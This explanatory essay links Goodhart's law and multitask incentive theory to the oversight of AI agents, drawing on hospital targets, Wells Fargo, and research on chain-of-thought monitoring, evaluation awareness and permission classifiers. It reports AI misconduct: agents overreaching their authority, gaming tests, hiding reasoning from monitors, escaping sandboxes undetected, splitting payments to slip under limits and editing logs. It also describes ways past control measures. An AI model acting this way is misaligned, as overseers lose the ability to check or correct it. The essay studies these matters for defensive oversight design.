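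Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) attribute the breakdown to people changing their conduct when they know that someone will use the data to control them.

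The invoice company might notice, for example, that suppliers complain less in weeks when the agent works well. If it then judges the agent by the number of complaints, the agent could nearly eliminate them by paying every bill without checking it, because suppliers rarely complain when they are paid.

Neither law condemns recording on its own. Campbell's applies when people base decisions on the indicator, and Goodhart's when they put pressure on it.

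### Why rewarding one task can starve another

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the economics in a 1991 paper on workers with more than one task. A worker puts effort *t*₁ into a task the employer can measure and *t*₂ into one it can't. The employer gains *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and the effort costs the worker *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The employer sees only a noisy reading of the first task, *x*₁ = *t*₁ + *ε*, where the error *ε* has variance *σ*². It pays a salary *β* plus a bonus *α* for each unit of *x*₁. If *r* stands for the worker's dislike of risk, the job is worth this much to her:

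*β* + *αt*₁ − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½*rα*²*σ*²

She works on the measured task until a little more effort costs her exactly *α*, and on the other until a little more would cost her anything at all. Given that response, the best bonus for the employer is:

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as she does more of it, and *C*₁₂ measures how much harder one task gets as she does more of the other. When the tasks compete for her attention, *C*₁₂ is positive and the employer should subtract the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaces. If that work is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero, even when the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

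A hypothetical clerk pays invoices and also checks them for fraud. She is happy to work eight hours for her salary and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she spends four hours on each task, as asked. Beyond eight hours she gets tired, at a cost of £2.50 times the square of the extra hours. Each task is worth £60 times the square root of the hours spent on it. The company can count payments but can't tell how carefully she checks, so it offers her £10 for each hour's worth of payments.

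| | Salary only | Salary and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hours paying invoices | 4 | 10 |
| Hours checking for fraud | 4 | 0 |
| Value of the work | £240 | £190 |
| Cost of her extra effort | £0 | £10 |
| Value left to share | £240 | £180 |

The bonus makes a ten-hour day worthwhile to her, but an hour of checking would take as much effort as an hour of payments and earn her nothing. Payments rise by 150%, so the bonus would look like a success in a report that counted only payments. If the company could measure checking equally well and paid £10 an hour for both, she would be content to do five hours of each, and the work would be worth £268.

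For an AI agent, *r* is zero because software has no aversion to risk. The denominator of the formula then becomes 1 and noise in the measurement stops mattering, but the subtraction in the numerator remains. Although the agent doesn't get tired, it has limited time and computing power for each task, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever the score rewards. So a developer who trains it only on speed should expect it to do less checking, even if it has no wish to cheat.

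Holmström and Milgrom also considered alternatives to bonuses. An employer can give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, or restrict what else a worker may do with her time. In their model, limits are partly a substitute for rewards the employer can't offer because it can't measure the work well enough.

### English hospitals under "targets and terror"

Between 2001 and 2005 the English health service ran something close to an experiment on this. Each year the government rated every health care organisation, or trust, at up to three stars, based on about 50 targets, a few of which mattered most. It published the ratings to shame the worst trusts, and their managers risked dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also measured performance, but without shaming or direct sanctions.

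Bevan and Hood collected the reported gains and the evidence against them:

| Target | Reported gain | Signs of gaming or bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients leave within 4 hours | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside. In 2004/05 the official rate was 96%, but 77% in a survey of patients |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000. The worst reached nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of trusts had "corrected" times to under 8 minutes |
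| Nobody waits over 12 months for planned admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland and 22% in Northern Ireland | Spot checks found deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts |

The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but response times improved dramatically only after the government made it a key target for the star ratings. This helps to separate the effect of recording from the effect of punishment. In some trusts' records, the number of responses then spiked just below eight minutes and dropped just above it, whereas accurate records would show a gradual decline. Trusts also disagreed about which emergency calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

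The worst case closely matches what the multitask model predicts. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and probably more.

Bevan and Hood say nobody can tell how far gaming offset the reported gains, because the government never audited the figures systematically. A trust that met its targets might have been doing well everywhere, neglecting whatever had no target, meeting targets in ways that defeated their purpose, or making up the figures. Its star rating would have been the same in each case.

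Other researchers tested for damage directly and found little. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010). The targets reduced waiting times in England, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals had taken effort away from less closely monitored care or sent patients home in worse health. Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) studied the four-hour emergency target across English hospitals and found large improvements between 2003 and 2006. They looked for neglect of unmeasured work and for ways of making the figures look better than the care, and found no evidence of either. An LSE page promoting Bevan's research quotes the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the system worked on waiting times.

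These findings are compatible with Bevan and Hood's. The later studies measured average effects across many hospitals, and 25 patients at one hospital could easily go unnoticed in such an average. No study had usable data on some kinds of care. But the averages do rule out the strongest version of the complaint, that every gain on a target comes at the expense of something else. Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve, and patients, doctors and ministers all wanted shorter waits.

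### Sales quotas and factory curtains

The American bank Wells Fargo set a target that did not match what its customers wanted. It tracked how many products each customer held, with a goal of eight, and pressed branch staff to meet sales quotas. In September 2016 regulators fined it $185 million because employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Some staff had also moved customers' money into new accounts to make them look active. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for such conduct. It later raised its estimate of the number of accounts to 3.5 million.

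The accounts existed, so the bank's count of them was roughly correct, but it no longer indicated what customers wanted. Complaints, internal investigations and a newspaper's reporting revealed the problem. These were also forms of monitoring, but nobody earned a bonus from them. The bank later abolished the sales goals but kept its records of accounts.

A factory experiment comes closer to testing the effect of observation alone. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a large mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see every production line. Members of his team took jobs on the lines. According to passages quoted by Markovitz Consulting, workers taught them "better ways" of doing the job that were faster, easier or safer, but warned them not to use these when managers came round, "because they'll get mad".

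Bernstein then hung curtains around some randomly chosen lines and left the others open. Output on the curtained lines rose by about 10% to 15%. The curtains blocked the managers' view, but the factory still counted the good units from each line. Workers could experiment without anyone objecting and without having to hide it.

The curtain experiment shows that observation can do harm even when no bonus depends on it, although the workers did fear a reprimand. The harm also came from watching how people worked rather than what they produced. Bernstein's *Making Transparency Transparent* finds that management scholarship has moved from observing organisations' results towards observing the details of individuals' activity. A monitor that reads an AI agent's whole trajectory observes activity in about as much detail as possible.

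### Training a model against its monitor

An AI agent that is paused in one session usually carries no lesson from it into the next, unlike a factory worker, who remembers a reprimand and hides his methods next time. This is because the numbers that make up the model don't change while it is in use. They change during training, so that is when a reward or penalty based on monitoring can do lasting damage.

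Penalising a model for what a monitor finds can hide misbehaviour without stopping it, as OpenAI researchers showed in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and had a second model read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The chain of thought often contained explicit plans to cheat. When the researchers added a penalty for such reasoning, the plans largely disappeared from the text, but much of the cheating continued. The change came from the penalty rather than from reading the reasoning.

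Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why the reasoning had been so revealing. If training rewards only the final result, the reasoning can take any form that helps to reach it, including an open statement of bad intent. Rewarding reasoning for looking safe, or merely for being short, removes that freedom. Training the answers to look good may also make the reasoning look better, because the same parts of a model help to produce both.

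They also describe a way that monitoring can distort behaviour that is harder to avoid. A developer might never penalise the reasoning but use it to find tasks that reward cheating, fix those tasks and train again. Over many rounds, the remaining cheating will tend to be the kind the monitor doesn't notice. Developers can also make simpler mistakes. Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally trained two of its models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, against their chains of thought.

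Training can make even a good test result hard to interpret. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 through training. In one test that put the model under strong pressure to falsify a log, it misbehaved in 95.2% of runs at an earlier stage and 0.7% at release. The share of runs in which its written reasoning discussed graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to think about the grader without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to distinguish the two.

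### Harder to monitor without any penalty

Models' reasoning may become less revealing for reasons other than training against a monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could weaken monitoring. One is solving problems without writing out the reasoning, which improved as models got better at predicting text and with some design changes. The other is controlling what the reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text produced by other models. OpenAI considers both imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

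The change has been quick. In March 2026 OpenAI still found it reassuring that *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*. On 2 December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its pre-release tests of models. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

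*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

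AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without triggering an alert 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models did so in under 15% of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated series of actions.

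These results arose without anyone punishing the models for what a monitor saw, so they weaken the case for relying on monitoring for a different reason from Campbell's or Goodhart's. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

In real incidents so far, agents have mostly left plenty of evidence. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, Rein (2026) judges that current AIs are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. He recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protecting the systems that record them as carefully as any other security system.

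### When the agent knows it is being tested

The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour when they are being observed. It is named after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) proposes a "synthetic" version for language models, which respond differently when a prompt says they are being observed. The term leaves open whether a model is aware of anything in the human sense.

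Several experiments have tested whether a model's belief that it is being tested changes its conduct. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes one in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. The model misbehaved covertly more often when they removed passages in which it recognised a test, and less often when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that invited cheating and added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

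At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective changed its success rate substantially, and naming a wrong objective moved the rate in the opposite direction.

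This may partly explain peralice's result, because the added sentence disclosed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. It also suggests that models can behave much as Campbell's contractors did, working towards whatever they think the test is. A wrong guess can make a model look worse than it is. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it seems largely to learn how a program would score them.

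AISI reported that in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If it was as suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox test, and behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, that could explain its whole improvement over Mythos 5. But a model can consider this possibility without acting on it, and Anthropic's audits linked such awareness to a specific choice in fewer than half of the transcripts.

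Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that a model whose good conduct depended on believing it was monitored might behave badly wherever it thought nobody kept logs, for instance on a system that handles sensitive data. Training may encourage this even if nobody intends it. As o3 learned to solve harder problems, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

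Telling agents about monitoring can also reduce the reasoning available to a monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. The invoice company might therefore get a fuller record by not mentioning the log in the agent's instructions, though a capable model may infer that the log exists.

One way to reduce the problem is to make tests more like ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, proposes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing personal details, and having the new model continue them. The invoice company could similarly test its agent on last month's invoices, which would give the agent fewer clues that it was being tested than invented invoices would.

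### Monitoring, targets and limits

Most of this evidence is against using the monitor's output as a target. The English ambulance trusts, Wells Fargo and OpenAI's 2025 experiment each had a reasonably informative record until somebody attached a reward or penalty to it. The evidence against letting people or agents know about monitoring is more mixed. The curtains raised output, but the sentence about a benchmark made Fable 5.2 cheat less. That effect would be useful if the company could make the agent expect a check every night. There is very little evidence that recording does harm when the agent doesn't know about it and nobody trains on the results.

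A company can't keep its records free of all consequences, though, because then it would have no reason to collect them. But it can choose consequences that are unlikely to distort the measure. Stopping a suspicious payment protects the money without training the agent to disguise the next one. Finding out why the agent made the payment is better than training it until the alerts stop. If a developer does train on one monitor's scores, the company can have staff check fifty payments a week by hand and keep the results out of training. If the scores improve but the hand-check results don't, the agent has probably learned to score well without behaving better. The survey of English patients provided this kind of separate check on the four-hour target, and it revealed a worrying gap between 96% and 77%.

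Enforced limits avoid part of the problem. The bank's £5,000 ceiling doesn't estimate how well the agent is behaving, so it gives the agent no estimate to inflate.

People game limits by changing what the limit applies to. Some English hospitals met a 12-hour target for moving emergency patients from trolleys to beds by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. An agent could similarly split an £8,000 invoice into two payments of £4,000 to stay under a payment limit. It might even treat this as helpful, and the gateway would record no refusal. Training can make this more likely if it rewards a model for finishing tasks in an environment with many restrictions, because the model gets practice at getting around them.

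A limit can also become a metric. If the finance director counts the gateway's refusals each month and asks the developer to reduce them, the agent may learn to send large invoices to staff. It may also learn to log in to the bank's website with a clerk's password, which would reduce refusals just as well.

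## Whether approving each action is real control

A company worried that its invoice agent might reach the bank by an unexpected route could make the agent ask before every action. The agent would propose each payment, search or login, and the payments manager would have to click "approve" before it went ahead. In principle this is very tight control, because the agent may take only the one action she has just approved.

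Approving each action gives the payments manager real control only if the software holds the action until she answers and she judges each request. An instruction to the agent can't guarantee that it will wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Even when the software does hold each action, if the manager approves requests without looking, it ensures only that she clicked.

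### How people answer approval prompts

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. The gap suggests that people read plans, though some of it probably arises because a plan can be wrong in more ways than a single command.

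A 97% approval rate would be fine if 97% of requests were harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people notice a harmful one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. An automated classifier, a model that judges whether an action should go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

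Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Security researchers call the testers' decline approval fatigue.

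Many users were already avoiding the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It also found that 62% had either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. So a system meant to have people approve each action often led them to grant almost all authority in advance.

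For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent.

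Closer attention wouldn't always help, because an approval prompt may not show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains.

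Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the rest was 67%, and the difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much people used agents. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to think that warning staff about the risks would be enough to make them look closely.

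### Weaknesses in the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. Its testers had no code of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than someone whose own database could be damaged. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. When the classifier reviewed actions instead, 2.4% of sessions did.

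But these were only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Suppose each method produced ten seriously harmful sessions, and the system flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automated ones. The harmful sessions would make up about 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones, even though the two methods had done equally badly. Users also chose their own method, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

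Approval worked better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds oversaw an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The third group blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions. Based on the differences Yan reports, the group that approved each action blocked about 60%, and the group that relied on automated review blocked about 54%.

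The people approving each action therefore did at least as well as the model. They had only 18 requests to review, so they had little time to tire, and the requests were described in everyday terms, such as payments and emails. Approval may work reasonably well when requests are few and easy to understand.

The rules did worst because most of them didn't set limits. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. People in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

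### How Anthropic's classifier decides

Anthropic now lets the classifier answer most requests in place of the user. It made this arrangement, auto mode, the default on many plans in August 2026 and later extended it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. Claude Code checks fixed rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "allow" rule lets it through, and an "ask" rule sends it to the user. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
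2. The agent may read files and edit those in its working folder without review, apart from a few exceptions such as protected locations.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent is told which rule applied and can try a safer method or ask the user.
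5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes.

The classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, because, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent might talk it into a bad decision. An agent therefore also can't deceive the classifier by leaving its real intentions out of its written reasoning.

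As Anthropic first described it, the classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking. Anything it flags goes to a second check, in which the model reasons before it decides. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

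By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside the company, deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing live systems and granting access rights. The user can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a shared project's history, but an explicit instruction to overwrite the history of a particular branch does.

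Some blocks, which Anthropic calls hard denies, stay in place whatever the user says. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets somewhere they shouldn't go. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the rule is only text in a list, and Anthropic warns that writing a replacement list without the defaults removes it. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in settings that a company's administrators control, because that rule applies before the classifier runs.

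Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped among its own staff:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have wiped out training work on hundreds of processors.
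- When someone asked for read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full control of the account.

Fixed limits could have stopped all three if somebody had thought to set them. Anthropic picked these cases, so we can't tell from them how often the classifier misses something similar.

### Outside tests of the classifier

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness independently in April. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the work wasn't, and 81% of the actions that should have been blocked went ahead.

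More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files within the project. An agent that can't delete something with a command can sometimes get the same effect by editing a file. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of the bad ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues chose hard cases on purpose, so these rates don't describe everyday work, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since.

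Anthropic made some of those changes after a test it arranged with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Part of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test mainly shows that the models resisted the attacks and left the classifier very little to catch.

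Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI security, accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" all day. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation. Three weeks later he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the agent's attempt.

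### When a limit becomes a probability

A classifier that blocks actions both monitors and controls the agent, like OpenAI's monitor that can pause a session. But it enforces its estimate of what the user has authorised rather than setting the agent's authority. The bank's £5,000 ceiling, by contrast, enforces a figure that somebody chose.

Repeated attempts are more dangerous when a classifier decides what to block. The bank refuses an £8,000 payment every time, but if a classifier blocks 89% of dangerous actions and its verdicts are independent, an agent that makes ten different attempts has about a 69% chance of getting at least one through. Returning to manual approval after three blocks reduces that to about 30%, but a person then makes the next decision and may be just as tired as Anthropic's testers. Real verdicts aren't independent, and an agent may give up after one refusal, so the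 true risk could be much lower or higher.

The company also cannot test a classifier completely in advance, although it can test a payment ceiling that way. A limit the user states in conversation can be lost, because Claude Code shortens long sessions to save space. If it drops the message that said "don't push", the classifier can no longer apply that limit. Anthropic's guide says that a "hard guarantee" needs a deny rule.

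Fixed rules can have gaps too. A rule that requires the user's approval for any command beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the same command with an option between "git" and "push". The classifier is supposed to assess what a command would do, however it is written. It can also allow an upload to the company's private store and block the same upload to a public one. A rule about the wording of commands is therefore weaker than withholding a credential, and a classifier may well be better than a badly written rule.

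In March, before these tests, Willison said he trusted a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections "a whole lot more" than auto mode. The two can be used together, so that the sandbox blocks the worst outcomes and the classifier checks the actions the sandbox still allows.

### Where a person's attention helps most

Approving single actions is only one way for people to oversee an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work:

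| Kind of work | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Listed things the agent must never delete, wrote standing instructions | They knew little about how the agent worked and felt they had little control over it |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Live watching | Glanced at logs, stopped the agent if it ran unusually long | The agent's stated reasons were unreliable, and correcting it midway often failed |
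| Later review | Read the changes, ran tests | They hadn't written the code, and had to read it again after every fix |

Most of the 17 participants focused on planning and later review. They rarely watched an agent work, probably because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ. In Wu and colleagues' larger and more recent survey, 57% said they watched their agent's output and stepped in when necessary, but only 20% logged or audited its actions.

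Setting limits beforehand is the only one of the four that can work without anyone's attention later, and only if software enforces the limits. Dhanorkar and colleagues count written instructions in the same category, but the developers found that agents sometimes ignored them. Later review works well for mistakes in code, because a programmer can usually undo a change, but it helps much less with a leaked password.

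People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands, judging by how many plans Claude Code's users reject. But several developers checked the plan instead of the work, assuming the agent had followed it. Approving a plan controls the agent only if something then makes the agent follow it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and again when it submits the finished changes. The second approval step catches departures from the plan that show up in the code, but not a file that the agent read or sent elsewhere along the way.

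Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that where checkpoints are placed matters more than how many there are. They want people to focus their attention just before actions that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain or likely to affect others. Of the 63 papers and documents about agents they examined, only six clearly showed where the checkpoints were, while 37 clearly showed records of what the agent had done.

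At thirty invoices an hour, the payments manager would face at least 360 prompts in a twelve-hour night, and Anthropic's testers were missing 19 of every 20 dangerous commands after the first 50 prompts. The company would do better to let the agent pay matching invoices under the bank's ceiling and have it ask her only when a supplier's account number changes. The prompt could show the old and new account numbers side by side, and she could call the supplier on the phone number already on file before answering.

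## Which controls catch which kinds of misbehaviour

Which control helps depends on what the agent does wrong. Phoning a supplier to confirm a new account number would reveal that the number came from a fraudster, but it would not help if an agent deleted the supplier database or claimed to have checked invoices it never opened.

### Seven classes of misbehaviour

- A destructive error damages something by mistake. The invoice agent means to clear duplicate suppliers from a test copy of the database and clears them from the real one.
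- Overreach means exceeding authority to complete the task, such as logging in to the bank as a clerk to pay an invoice the gateway refused.
- In hijacking by prompt injection, somebody else's hidden instructions steer the agent, like the white text that gives a new account number.
- Gaming a measure or falsifying a report makes the work look better than it is. The agent marks every invoice "checked" because the finance director counts the ticks.
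- A harmful sum of permitted actions does damage that no single step would, like the twelve payments of £4,900.
- Unsanctioned coordination happens when agents share information or divide up work through a channel nobody gave them for the purpose. The payroll agent leaves salaries in a shared folder, and the agent that emails suppliers picks them up.
- Deliberate concealment means acting to keep a person or an automated check from seeing what the agent did, for example by editing the payment log.

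Hijacking and overreach can lead to the same payment, but they have different causes. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior* similarly distinguishes an agent that an attacker exploits from one that is itself the threat. Better training on the limits of its authority might stop an agent from overreaching but leave it open to hijacking.

Harm that results from a combination of actions is the hardest to attribute to a single cause. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method that safety engineers use to find hazards in how a system's parts interact. They point out that a system can cause harm even when every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it to.

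One incident can involve several kinds of misbehaviour. An agent that logs in as a clerk and then deletes the record of the login has overreached and concealed it, and the company may need a separate control for each.

### Matching controls to classes

The table compares enforced limits, monitoring, and the instructions and training that shape an agent's conduct across the seven classes of misbehaviour. Monitoring here includes a person or program that can intervene. Evidence is "strong" if the effect follows from the design or appears consistently in good tests, "moderate" if it rests on one good test or a few incidents, and "weak" if it is mostly argument. The grades don't draw on the three incidents described below, so those incidents can serve as a test.

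| | Enforced limit | Monitoring | Instructions and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Destructive error** | Prevents it if the agent's credential can't delete. A delay before deletion limits the loss. *Moderate* | Prevents it only by checking the action first, as Anthropic's classifier did with 89% of planted commands. Otherwise detects it too late. *Moderate* | Make it rarer, but an agent that mistakes real data for test data may not see that a rule applies. *Weak* |
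| **Overreach** | Prevents it unless the agent finds another route, as OpenAI's long-running model did. *Moderate* | Detects much of it, because agents often write down what they are doing. OpenAI doesn't know how much it misses. *Moderate* | Make it much rarer. Clear rules cut reaching outside the sandbox by 68% to 96% in Siren. *Moderate, as real use may differ* |
| **Prompt injection** | Prevents the harmful action if software tracks where each value came from, as CaMeL does. *Strong* | Detects it if the action doesn't fit the task, but the hidden text may fool the monitor too. *Weak* | Make it rarer. About one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. *Moderate, as attackers adapt* |
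| **Gaming or false reports** | Prevents tampering with a score the agent can't reach, but not a false statement. *Weak* | Detects it if somebody checks the work separately, as the survey of English patients did. *Strong* | Can make it worse, because training on a score rewards whatever raises the score. *Strong* |
| **Harmful sums** | Limits the total through a cumulative cap. A cap on single actions doesn't help. *Strong for payments, weak for leaks* | Detects them if the monitor reads the whole trajectory. OpenAI gives no counts. *Weak* | Do little, because the rules allow every step. *Weak* |
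| **Unsanctioned coordination** | Prevents it if the agents share nothing they can write to. *Weak* | Detects it if somebody compares sessions, since one agent's note may look harmless. *Weak* | May reduce it, but developers also train agents to work together. *Weak* |
| **Deliberate concealment** | Prevents log tampering if the agent can't write to the log. *Weak* | Detects it while the agent's reasoning reveals the plan. *Moderate* | Can drive it out of sight if developers punish the reasoning that reveals it. *Moderate* |

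The table has no separate column for approval prompts, which are enforced limits that depend on a person's attention. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

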